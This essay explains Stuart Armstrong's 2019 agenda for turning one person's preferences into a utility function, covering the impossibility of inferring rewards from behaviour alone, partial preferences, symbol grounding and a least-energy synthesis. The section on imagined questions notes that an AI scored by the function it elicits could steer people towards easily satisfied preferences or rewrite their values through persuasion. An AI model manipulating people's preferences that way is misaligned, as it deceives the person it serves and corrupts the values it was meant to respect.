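# Stuart Armstrong's 2019 agenda for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function

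## What the agenda set out to do, and why behaviour is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer observes an agent's behaviour and infers what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores actions or outcomes, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high score. Nobody knows how to write a good reward function for most interesting tasks, so AI safety researchers have looked for ways for machines to learn from people what they want.

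Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published "Research Agenda v0.9" in June 2019. It is a plan for turning one person's preferences into a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The plan starts with a single human, H, at about one moment, and ends with a function that Armstrong writes as U_H, which an AI could then pursue on that person's behalf. He set aside the separate question of how to combine many people's functions.

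Armstrong wants U_H to be adequate rather than elegant. An AI could maximise an adequate function without disaster, and the function would respect what the person strongly prefers. He worries that someone who tidies a person's values into a few clean principles may throw out things the person cares about. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he pointed out that consistency can be easy to achieve, since a mind with completely flat preferences already has it.

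The agenda has four parts. The first is a search for what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are judgements that one situation is better than another, made inside a person's mental model of a small part of the world. The second is the synthesis of these preferences into the utility function U_H. In the third, Armstrong considers what a real AI could do with a definition far too complicated to compute exactly, and in the fourth he lists the method's limits. He said in the interview that readers tend to have strong opinions about the synthesis, but he regards the search for partial preferences as the more important half of the theory.

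Armstrong estimated that the whole approach had a 10% chance, or somewhat more, of leading to a safe AI, and that there was a 95% chance some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods. He saw many gaps in implementation but no large conceptual hole, though he warned that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, could have said the same of their plan to develop AI over a summer. He conceded that the project was extremely ambitious, but argued that if AI comes to determine most of humanity's future, somebody will have settled all the questions it addresses, knowingly or not.

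Most of the agenda is needed only because inverse reinforcement learning, as it stands, does not work on people, which Armstrong had already helped to prove.

### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use three mathematical objects to describe a person. The policy, π, is what the person does in each situation. The reward, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward explain the person's behaviour when p(R) = π.

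The observer in their set-up knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up, so watching for longer would add nothing. But the observer has to infer two unknowns, p and R, from π alone.

Take someone who always picks cake over salad. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner's rule | Predicted choice | What an AI maximising the reward would serve |
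|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the higher reward | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the lower reward | Cake | Salad |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the reward | Cake | Either |

No meal the person ever orders will separate these explanations. Yet an AI that relied on the wrong one could serve the person salad.

The general proof also uses the indifferent planner. For any policy π and any reward R, the planner p that ignores its input and always outputs π satisfies p(R) = π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

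An AI cannot rule out high regret by being cautious, either. Regret is the difference between the reward the best possible policy would have earned and the reward the AI's policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an AI does without knowing the reward, its regret under some candidate reward is at least half the worst possible. Suppose the AI serves either cake or salad, and each is worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret at one meal is 2, when the AI serves a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the AI chooses by tossing a coin, its expected regret can still be 1.

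Researchers had known for years about milder ambiguities in rewards. Doubling every reward is harmless because it changes no choice. Other ambiguities shrink when one watches a rational agent in many different environments. Ambiguity about rationality remains however many environments one observes, because an anti-rational planner with a reversed reward behaves exactly like the original person in all of them.

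### Why simplicity does not pick the sensible explanation

An obvious objection is that anti-rational planners are contrived, and scientists prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann take this preference, Occam's razor, in its most general form, where an object's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Their argument begins with a lower bound on length. Feeding a reward R to a planner p that fits it produces the policy π in one short step, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. They then construct pairs that are only slightly longer than the policy. Given a program for π, a few extra lines produce the indifferent planner, which is paired with a reward of zero everywhere. A few lines also produce a reward that pays 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, which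 is paired with a greedy planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Negating both this planner and its reward gives the anti-rational pair.

The greedy explanation is the sensible one in the cake and salad example, but it is absurd for a whole human life because it treats every blunder and forgotten appointment as exactly what the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove it and call it a conjecture. They point to anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted their offers for goods. A sensible explanation has to state how much of each offer is anchoring and how much is desire, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and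 one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions. A sensible explanation has to settle all of this using information that π does not contain.

The conjecture is plausible, but much of the problem remains without it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a couple of minus signs, whatever pair one starts from. So even if the sensible explanation is the shortest of all, the one that reverses every preference is only a few characters longer.

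Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short to write. The restriction is informal, but it weakens the result only slightly, because whoever designed the rigged language would need to know the sensible explanation beforehand. Counting running time as well as length does not help identify the sensible explanation, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone. A rule that planner and reward must be about equally complex would exclude the three simple pairs but admit mixtures of them.

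All this concerns an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to go on. People routinely judge what others want and when they have acted irrationally, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn by observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern what counts as a preference, or as roughly rational conduct, and no record of behaviour can supply them. An everyday example is that people generally try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", and hope that a small set of such assumptions, with enough data, would determine the rest.

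### What successful methods assume

Other researchers have recovered preferences from imperfect agents, or proved when this is possible, but each result relies partly on something besides behaviour.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who give in to temptation. Its agents discount the future hyperbolically, for example by dividing a reward's value by one plus the delay in days. Such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because it values the later reward at only $55, yet it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. It may also set out for a vegetarian café but stop at a donut shop on the way. The paper's program was given two episodes in which an agent ate donuts and a third in which it reached the café by a detour that avoided the donut shop. The program assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the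 café, whereas a model without temptation would have inferred a preference for donuts.

The added assumption is a fixed set of possible agents, which may have true or false beliefs, may or may not discount the future, may or may not foresee their own weakness, and act with some random noise. The set does not include an anti-rational agent. Evans and colleagues measured success against human judgement, which brings in the judges' own normative assumptions. Only 54% of the 50 judges favoured the café, plus or minus seven percentage points. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of learning "requires us to build in assumptions".

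Richer data can reveal more about preferences than one might expect. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell studied choices such as an emergency doctor's decision to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose a needless treatment does harm c and a missed heart attack does harm 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected harm is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. If a doctor starts to treat at a probability of 20%, an observer can conclude that this doctor thinks a missed heart attack is four times as bad as a needless treatment. The observer learns nothing about c from cases in which the diagnosis is certain.

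The method even works for some doctors who decide badly, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. But Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor uses the rule with the lowest expected loss given that limitation, and that the observer knows how symptoms and illnesses go together. They also rule out the anti-rational doctor by assuming that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. When they assumed only that the doctor was "close to optimal", they found that even unlimited data would not reveal c.

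The theory of 2025 and 2026 is mostly about a different assumption, that people are "softly" optimal: they choose better options more often, with odds that rise exponentially with the difference in value. On the simplest version of that rule, someone who takes cake nine times in ten values it above salad by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2 units. Only the difference is recoverable. For sequences of choices, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) both set out what remains ambiguous. Let h be any function that gives each state a number. Then the reward

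r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state, β the discount on the future and E the average over possible next states. In effect the agent receives a payment on entering a state and returns it on leaving, so no route gains an advantage. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general spaces of states and actions.

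This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes, when two rewards that had implied the same behaviour may imply different actions. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the remedies in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists often assume that they know the person's beliefs, the discount factor and the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". If the assumed anchor reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gets the rewards wrong. They also note that setting each choice's reward to the logarithm of its probability always gives a perfect fit. This is closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever one does. Observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant, but only if the agent is already assumed to be softly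 optimal. Without that assumption, the reversed planner with the reversed reward would fit the same observations equally well.

An observer can learn about a person's preferences even if that person does not act optimally from the start. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what is good, such as a viewer trying film genres before settling on thrillers. If the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, an observer can find the best action by copying the learner's latest one, but cannot in general learn how much better it is than the others. To estimate the sizes of the rewards, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the learner converges on soft optimality. Both assumptions tie behaviour to the true reward in advance. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise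 relies on some players being approximately optimal, and where the exact reward cannot be recovered, it aims for one that preserves their strategic behaviour.

None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, but it shows that modest assumptions can let us infer a great deal from behaviour when they hold, which they never quite do for people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any realistic model of how preferences produce behaviour will be wrong somewhere. The key question is then whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

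Armstrong and Mindermann sketched another way forward in an appendix, using a hand of poker as an example. Alice holds strong cards and calls Bob, who is betting with great confidence. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. A program for the first motive estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while a program for the second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in this hand, but someone who could read Alice's program would know what she wanted, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest. In the agenda, Armstrong applies the same idea to people, and his basic normative assumption is that their preferences lie in their mental models.

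## Identifying the pieces of a person's preferences

### Partial preferences

Each partial preference that Armstrong wants to find compares two situations that differ in only one respect. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Another is the thought that one had better not go down a certain alley, because a mugger might be there. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described someone who would like company at the cinema. That person's mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend who may or may not come, and almost nothing else affects it. Armstrong calls the preference partial because nobody could work out from such a small model what the person would want in every circumstance.

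Each partial preference has a weight, which is its strength relative to the person's other preferences. For example, fear of the alley might outweigh the wish to get home quickly. Armstrong uses the weights to settle conflicts when he combines the preferences, so only their relative sizes matter.

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because their words and actions are less reliable. People lie about what they want in politics, in court and in everyday conversation, and they often act against their own wishes. When people know they are lying, it is generally because their words differ from their mental models, which Armstrong takes to be their real preferences.

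This choice avoids the impossibility result because the rational and the anti-rational cake-eater have different mental models. The rational one thinks of the cake as the better dish, and the anti-rational one thinks of it as the worse. Armstrong admits that "the universe does not compel us" to make this choice.

The choice also conflicts with some forms of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of. If only inputs and outputs count towards that role, two people who would respond identically to every situation must want the same things, whereas Armstrong allows that they might not. Functionalists who also count how internal states affect one another have less reason to object.

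One reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, doubted that anything in the mind is a preference and suspected that people read preferences into patterns of action. Armstrong can accept part of this, because he is choosing what to call a preference rather than claiming to have discovered preferences in the mind. But his approach requires people to have mental models that a researcher could identify and tell apart, and only psychology and neuroscience can show whether they do.

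### Three formal definitions

Armstrong needed three attempts to define a partial preference mathematically. In *Partial preferences and models*, from March 2019, he divided the description of a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which they are not. Given two settings of the foreground, y⁺ and y⁻, the partial preference is the judgement that the world (y⁺, z) is better than the world (y⁻, z) for every setting z of the background. When Armstrong wonders whether to walk or run home, Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft are in the background. They stay there only while their values are within a normal range, since he would change his pace if Voyager 2 were about to land on him.

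For any given background, this definition compares just two worlds, so it cannot express the simple view that the world is better the more people smile, which ranks three smiles above two and two above one. Armstrong switched to preorders in *Toy model piece #1* in July 2019. A preorder is a ranking that may leave some worlds uncompared, but if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Preorders can express the view about smiles, but they also allow many structures that people rarely have in mind, and Armstrong needed a complicated optimisation to turn them into numbers. He told a reader of *Partial preferences and models* that preorders were much less intuitive as a picture of how people think.

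The version of September 2019, in *Toy model piece #4*, starts from a single change to the world. Let l be a rule that makes the change, for example by replacing a chocolate ice cream with a kick in the groin, or by removing one person. If X is the set of worlds to which the rule applies, the partial preference is

x > l(x) for every x in X,

where > means "is better than". The rule must be one-to-one, so it never turns two different worlds into the same one. Applying it repeatedly gives a chain of worlds, each worse than the one before. In a chain of m worlds, two worlds that are n steps apart differ in utility by n/(m − 1). As an illustration, take four worlds that are alike except that three, two, one or no people are smiling. Each smile is worth a third, and the best and worst worlds differ by 1. If the rule eventually leads back to where it started, all the worlds in the loop have the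 same utility.

A reader pointed out that one rule cannot turn apples into both bananas and peaches, so it cannot express a preference for apples over both. Armstrong would treat that preference as two partial preferences.

Another reader had found a more serious problem in the July version. Suppose someone wants more social connection when everybody has food, water and shelter, and wants to live in a country with a good safety net when they are extremely poor. These preferences concern different worlds and form separate chains. The July method centred every chain on zero, so the comfortable worlds scored no better on average than the poor ones. The September definition avoids this by specifying only the differences within a chain. But the comparison between comfort and poverty then has to come from another source, such as a partial preference about poverty itself.

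### What the symbols in a person's head refer to

An AI that could find the thought "I wish I was rich" in someone's brain would still have to work out which pattern of activity stands for "rich" and what that pattern refers to in the world. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and Armstrong treats it as a question about prediction. He defines an internal variable X as a symbol for an external variable x, within a given set of environments, if knowing X allows one to predict x well in those environments.

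In *Syntax vs semantics*, Armstrong illustrates grounding with a greenhouse that ought to be empty. An alarm goes off when someone opens the door and breaks a circuit. It catches careless burglars but misses anyone who climbs through a window, so it is a much better guide to the state of the circuit than to the presence of an intruder. A heat-sensing camera works in more situations, though a burglar could spray the lens with paint that blocks infrared, and a bear could set it off. A human guard is even harder to fool, but a burglar disguised as a table might get past the guard and be caught by the camera. No detector is right in every environment, so on this view grounding is a matter of degree.

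Several meanings can fit a symbol equally well if the environment is narrow enough. If a programmer trains an image classifier on black cats and white dogs, its output could mean either "cat" or "black" until the classifier is tested on a white cat. Armstrong calls the concepts that normally accompany a concept its web of connotations. In *Web of properties*, he gives the example of good people, who in ordinary life also tend to be loyal, considerate, kind and truthful. Since most partial preferences are about ordinary life, a grounding that does not separate these qualities is often good enough for an AI.

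The connotations of a concept such as "good" stop occurring together in unfamiliar situations. Someone could then reduce "good" to one principle, such as maximising total welfare, or try to keep the whole web of connotations. Armstrong would happily leave an ageing relative with an AI that kept the web, but not with one that followed the principle, because it might kill the relative if everyone else gained enough. Other concepts, such as "natural", have no satisfactory general meaning. A genetically engineered cow is not natural, but breeders might produce the same cow by selection, and so might natural selection under pressures that people had created by accident. For "natural", Armstrong would fall back on connotations such as healthy, traditional and non-polluting, which are easier to apply in strange settings.

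The predictive test has a weakness that Armstrong calls symbol grounding overfitting. The brain has billions of neurons, so a researcher free to combine their activity in any way would find some combination that matched almost anything over the study period, such as local rainfall. He concludes that researchers must be careful about which internal variables they allow, but gives no rule for choosing them.

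In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) described another way for a symbol to pass the test. For example, a person might feel fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer unaware of either feeling might credit the person with a single symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature correctly, although the person has no such symbol. This is awkward for the agenda because Armstrong looked inside the head to find the person's own models, and an observer who invents models that merely predict well gains little over one who only watches behaviour.

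Armstrong argues that people define many of their inner concepts with words they share with others, so their meanings roughly agree, at least in typical situations. That should help with concepts such as "rich" and "mugger". It helps less with gut reactions, which philosophers call aliefs. Armstrong suggests treating these as subconscious partial preferences. Some are welcome, such as fear of touching a fire, but someone who is afraid of flying may wish they were not. Someone on a roller coaster wants to be a little afraid but not terrified.

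### Imagined questions

At any moment a person is thinking about very few of their preferences. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea is not thinking about music or politics, though they could give an opinion on either if a friend asked. Armstrong reaches these other preferences with one-step hypotheticals, short imagined events that would lead the person to form a mental model and make a judgement within it. *One-step hypothetical preferences* gives a friend's question, an email and something on television as examples. The person does not have to reply, because Armstrong wants the thought that the event would prompt.

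Armstrong imagines every possible short intervention over a period such as a week. He treats each as the first of that week, so that one doesn't affect the person's answer to another. For each intervention, he considers the mental model the person would use and the judgement they would make. The sign of the judgement shows which situation they prefer, and its size gives the weight of that preference. Nobody could do this to a real person, so the AI has to estimate the answers.

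Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, applied the idea to a person pricing a small violin. The imagined answers average about 5.5 but vary widely. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and the word "handmade" changes them too. The average is one candidate for the true valuation. Another would give more weight to the evening answers, because there are fewer of them, and a third would depend on whether the person's morning, midday or evening mood best represents them. In practice, an AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin began to change, so it would have to learn from their other valuations how time of day and wording tend to affect their answers.

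A commenter called tailcalled asked why the later answers should be considered tainted, when people's opinions usually improve as they think. The reply that fits the agenda is that Armstrong wants the person's current preferences. Further thought may well improve them, but an AI that guides the thinking could also choose what the person concludes.

Asking a person hypothetical questions is risky because a question can create the preference it asks about. Armstrong warns that the more a questioner interacts with someone, the more extreme the preferences it can produce. An AI that will later be scored by the utility function it is working out has a reason to steer the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong believes that designers can remove this incentive, but he also keeps the hypotheticals short as a further precaution. He accepts "Imagine that you and your family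 are in space", but not a long description that might sway the listener.

Even a brief question may not reveal a preference that the person already had. Few people have a settled view on whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, for example. A commenter called Avturchin asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, and Armstrong replied "a bit of both". He expects answers to unusual questions to contradict each other more than answers to everyday ones, but not to be random, and he thinks the way they vary with the wording is useful information. The method therefore creates some of the preferences it measures and relies on the synthesis to deal with them.

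A person's answer to a single question can draw on many partial preferences. During the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, a relic said to be part of the True Cross was in danger. Armstrong imagines that ten firefighters could save it, with a 10% chance that all of them would die. One person might feel only that no object is worth a human life, which is a simple partial preference. Armstrong considers the relic's history, the feelings of religious people, and that firefighters accept risks and are probably young. He also reasons that a 10% chance of ten deaths should count about the same as one certain death, and decides against sending them in. He treats this answer as a collection of partial preferences, connected by reasoning that reflects his meta-preferences (his preferences about his own preferences). An AI that recorded only his final answer would miss that he would change his mind if the risk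 were lower.

Preferences can also depend on circumstances. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong considers someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to want apples again. A one-step hypothetical about tomorrow would record this mistaken prediction. He calls this a known problem and a strong practical argument for studying preferences over a longer time, although doing so also gives an AI more opportunity to influence them. If the person has a general wish for variety, it would partly make up for the error.

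Conditional meta-preferences are riskier. For example, if someone wants to adopt any view that has a convincing argument behind it, a persuasive AI could rewrite their values. Armstrong accepts such preferences only if the condition could be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person. He would give more weight to preferences that fit a consistent story about who the person is or wants to be.

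Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world in which plants are conscious. People are unfamiliar with these situations, and the web of connotations may have broken down, since it is unclear whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the usual sense. The designer chooses to give these answers less weight, and can do so even when the person is certain of them. Some of the answers are mistaken because people often imagine that reaching a goal will bring lasting satisfaction when it would not.

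An AI could instead ask what people would want once they were in the distant situation, but the answer might depend on the path they took to get there, and the AI might be able to choose that path. For example, someone who became poor through medical bankruptcy might want different things from someone who became poor through one bad investment.

### How much of this a machine could learn by itself

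Once an AI has collected a person's partial preferences, it has to extend them to situations the person has never considered. Armstrong wrote in the agenda that standard machine learning should already be able to do this. One commenter disagreed, giving the example of a person who values positive conscious experience. To extend that preference to every possible world, an AI would need to know which physical systems have such experiences, and nobody knows how to tell. Armstrong replied that this question belongs to symbol grounding, and agreed that current methods could not solve it.

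Moving the problem makes the agenda tidier, but grounding is poorly suited to solving it. The greenhouse test works because someone can check for an intruder. In an unfamiliar physical system, there is no agreed way to check for conscious experience, so there is nothing for the internal variable to predict. The commenter suggested studying how people reason philosophically about such questions, and perhaps teaching that to an AI.

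In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Charlie Steiner liked the design better than most proposals of its kind but had doubts about it as a whole. It reminded him of early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before much larger models with few hand-made parts did better, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. He also suspected that much of the difficulty is hidden in the step of eliciting partial preferences. To extract both a person's judgement and the model behind it, an AI would already need a good grasp of how people attribute beliefs and desires to one another.

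Armstrong did not think that a large model trained to predict people would find their values on its own. People talk about values at a level of abstraction above biology and below population statistics, while a model trained only to predict will tend towards finer detail. A commenter objected that people's brains also encode things differently, yet travellers learn the values of foreigners. The commenter thought the problem was just generalisation, which the whole field of machine learning is working on. A system could look for cases where its candidate interpretations conflict and ask people about those.

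Steiner answered that "generalising well" covers several tasks. One is to predict more answers like those in the training data. Another is to handle new kinds of case, such as writing 33 in binary after learning only the numbers 0 to 20. A third is to do better than the flawed people who supplied the data. Progress on the first does not guarantee progress on the others, and training data alone never determines how to go beyond it, so some of the information has to come from the designers. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion about normative assumptions. Steiner and Armstrong agree that people must supply some of the information, but differ over how much to design by hand.

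In November 2019 Armstrong gave a reason for deliberately designing much of the process for identifying preferences. He argued that an AI needs a theory of mind, an understanding of other people's beliefs and desires, to infer what people want. Humans use theirs instinctively and cannot easily explain it. Things people do without effort are often hard to program, an observation known as Moravec's paradox, so he thought developers would find it very hard to give an AI a theory of mind and would have to do so deliberately. A commenter replied that the same argument applies to recognising cats in pictures, where general learning methods beat hand-made solutions. Armstrong conceded that such methods might also work for theory of mind, given the right data, but said they would not settle preferences that people had never fully formed.

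Later developments support the commenter's view, since language models now discuss what people believe, want and fear fluently and in detail, though nobody wrote a theory of mind into them. Armstrong had also predicted in 2020 that the GPT series would level off at or near the best human ability, because a simplified model of how people write would be good enough. Language models have since surpassed that level in parts of mathematics. However, their developers trained them with reinforcement learning as well as on text, and Armstrong had listed reinforcement learning among the pressures that could push a model towards a deeper understanding.

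Accurate prediction would not solve the original problem. A model that could predict everything a person would ever say or do would provide no more information than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has. It might predict the violin's price at every hour of the day without showing which price should count as the person's preference.

Language models do have one advantage over that observer, because they learn from many passages in which people explain what somebody wanted and why that person failed to get it. These explanations contain many of the normative assumptions that people share. A developer who relies on them is assuming that people are mostly right about one another's wishes, which is reasonable in everyday cases. The assumption helps much less where people have no shared judgement for a model to learn from. In Steiner's example, people who agree about health today might disagree,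 given better technology, about whether a person who wants to stay healthy should be content to become a cyborg.

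## Combining the pieces into one utility function

### The choice of a utility function

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He chose one as the output mainly because it tends to be stable. An agent that can rewrite its own goals has little reason to replace a utility function, since the replacement would usually lead to worse outcomes by the original function's standard. Contradictory preferences lack this stability, and Armstrong would rather resolve them deliberately than let them drift at random until they happen to stop. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations than other kinds of goal.

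U_H has to cover the person's own states, such as being satisfied with life, as well as the state of the world at one moment. It also has to cover the past, because people care about things like not speaking ill of the dead.

One commenter on the agenda agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but doubted that it should produce a utility function. The commenter gave the example of a robot that should be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. Corrigibility is a property of how the robot makes decisions, whereas a utility function scores outcomes. To express corrigibility as a utility function, a designer needs one step that infers the decision process from the state of the world and another that converts the score for that process into utility. A robot that predicted imperfectly could make new mistakes at each step. But the commenter conceded that tying goals to the world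 in this way might be what keeps them stable as a robot becomes more intelligent.

A utility function must also rank every pair of outcomes or treat them as equal, a requirement called completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that human preferences do not meet it. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the options and still not be indifferent, because political freedom and material security have no common measure.

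In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) applies a test philosophers use for incommensurability to Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly better chance of helping to defeat the Nazis would make joining the better option. The student would still be torn, so the options are incommensurable. A weighted sum always ranks the options or makes them equal, so it cannot represent his situation.

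Armstrong's stability argument is a possible reply, and *Why Not Subagents?* develops it with an example about pizza. John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But John refuses to go from mushroom to anchovy and David refuses to go from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can end up keeping mushroom when two swaps would have got them pepperoni. They do better by agreeing beforehand that each will give up his veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni some of the times they would have got mushroom. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would have the same reason to fill them. The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers.

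Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires complete preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid a series of losing trades by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Jeremy Gillen put the case for self-modification to Zhi-Xuan online, and Zhi-Xuan replied that an agent could plan ahead without filling its gaps. Gillen thought such an agent might behave exactly like one with complete preferences. He added that if designers would be happy with any of several complete sets of preferences, they could pick one.

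Even if Gillen is right about stability, an agent can fill the gaps in its preferences in many ways, and Armstrong's synthesis has to choose one for the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI would then steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a view. They would instead align AI with norms that people agree on for each social role, such as that of a good assistant.

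Developers often hide these gaps when they collect data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises current alignment methods for making people choose between two options without letting them say the options are incomparable. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals could allow that answer, but his method of combining preferences would treat it as if the question had never been asked.

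Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference records that one option is better without recording why. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on their critique with a review of 94 papers, most of which use preferences as a stand-in for values without ever defining those values. Armstrong's agenda is less open to this criticism than most, because each partial preference comes with the mental model behind it, although the finished utility function keeps only the numbers.

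### From adding preferences to balancing them

In June 2019 Armstrong proposed combining preferences by addition. Machine learning would first group similar preferences and extend each group to every possible world. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. Without this step, a function could match every judgement the person had made and still be useless in a new situation. The AI would then put the preferences on a common scale, multiply each by its weight and add them together.

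The choice of scale affects how much each preference counts. In *Toy model piece #2*, Armstrong considers a scale on which every preference averages zero across all worlds and has a maximum of 1. For example, with eleven worlds, a preference for one world over all the others gives that world 1 and each of the others −0.1. A preference against one world gives it −10 and each of the others 1, so it has ten times the spread and much more influence on the sum. Armstrong finds this acceptable because satisfying the second preference rules out only one world, while satisfying the first rules out ten.

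Armstrong expected adding preferences together to produce sensible compromises, since preferences are rarely completely opposed. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. The synthesis would also correct for mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected, the AI would count the happiness and respect. It would discourage the relationship if it would bring neither.

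Later that year, in *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong dropped simple addition because it failed in a small example. The example has five outcomes and five preferences, A>B, B>C, A>C, B>D and B>E, each with a weight of 1. Each preference adds a half to the better outcome's score and subtracts a half from the worse one's. A wins two comparisons and scores 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1. They tie even though the person judged A to be better than B. If the person were then asked to compare B with a sixth outcome and judged B to be better, B would overtake A.

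Addition also puts A too far above C. With only A>B and B>C, the distance between A and C would be 1. Including A>C doubles that distance to 2, although the other two preferences already imply A>C.

In Armstrong's replacement, each preference sets a target distance between its two outcomes, equal to its weight. The method then finds the utility function U that comes closest to all the targets at once. When every preference compares just two outcomes, it minimises

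E(U) = Σ wᵢ · (wᵢ − [U(better outcome) − U(worse outcome)])²

where wᵢ is the weight of preference i and the sum covers all the preferences. Armstrong calls this quantity the energy of U. A preference that compares more than two outcomes contributes an average over its pairs.

In the example, let U(B) = 0, since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. D and E each appear in only one comparison, so they take exactly their target value of −1. A and C lie equally far above and below B, at a and −a. The three preferences that involve them contribute 2(1 − a)² + (1 − 2a)², which is smallest when a = 2/3. A and C are therefore 4/3 apart, a compromise between the distance of 2 that A>B and B>C would produce alone and the distance of 1 that A>C would produce alone.

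If A>C has a weight of 4, a number chosen for illustration, the expression becomes 2(1 − a)² + 4(4 − 2a)², and the distance between A and C rises to about 3.78. The weight both raises the target to 4 and quadruples the penalty for missing it. With the higher target alone, the distance would be about 3.33. Armstrong uses the weight for both purposes because he thinks that people who prefer something only slightly also tend not to mind much whether they get it. He accepts that this might not hold for other agents.

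| Outcome | Addition | Least energy, all weights 1 | Least energy, A>C has weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −0.67 | −1.89 |
| D | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| E | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Strengthening A>C also moves C from above D and E to below them, though nobody compared C with either.

The method can also resolve contradictory preferences. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three preferences have equal weight, A, B and C get equal utility. If the preference for A over B has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, A ends up 1.2 above B with C halfway between, which keeps the strongest preference and reverses the other two.

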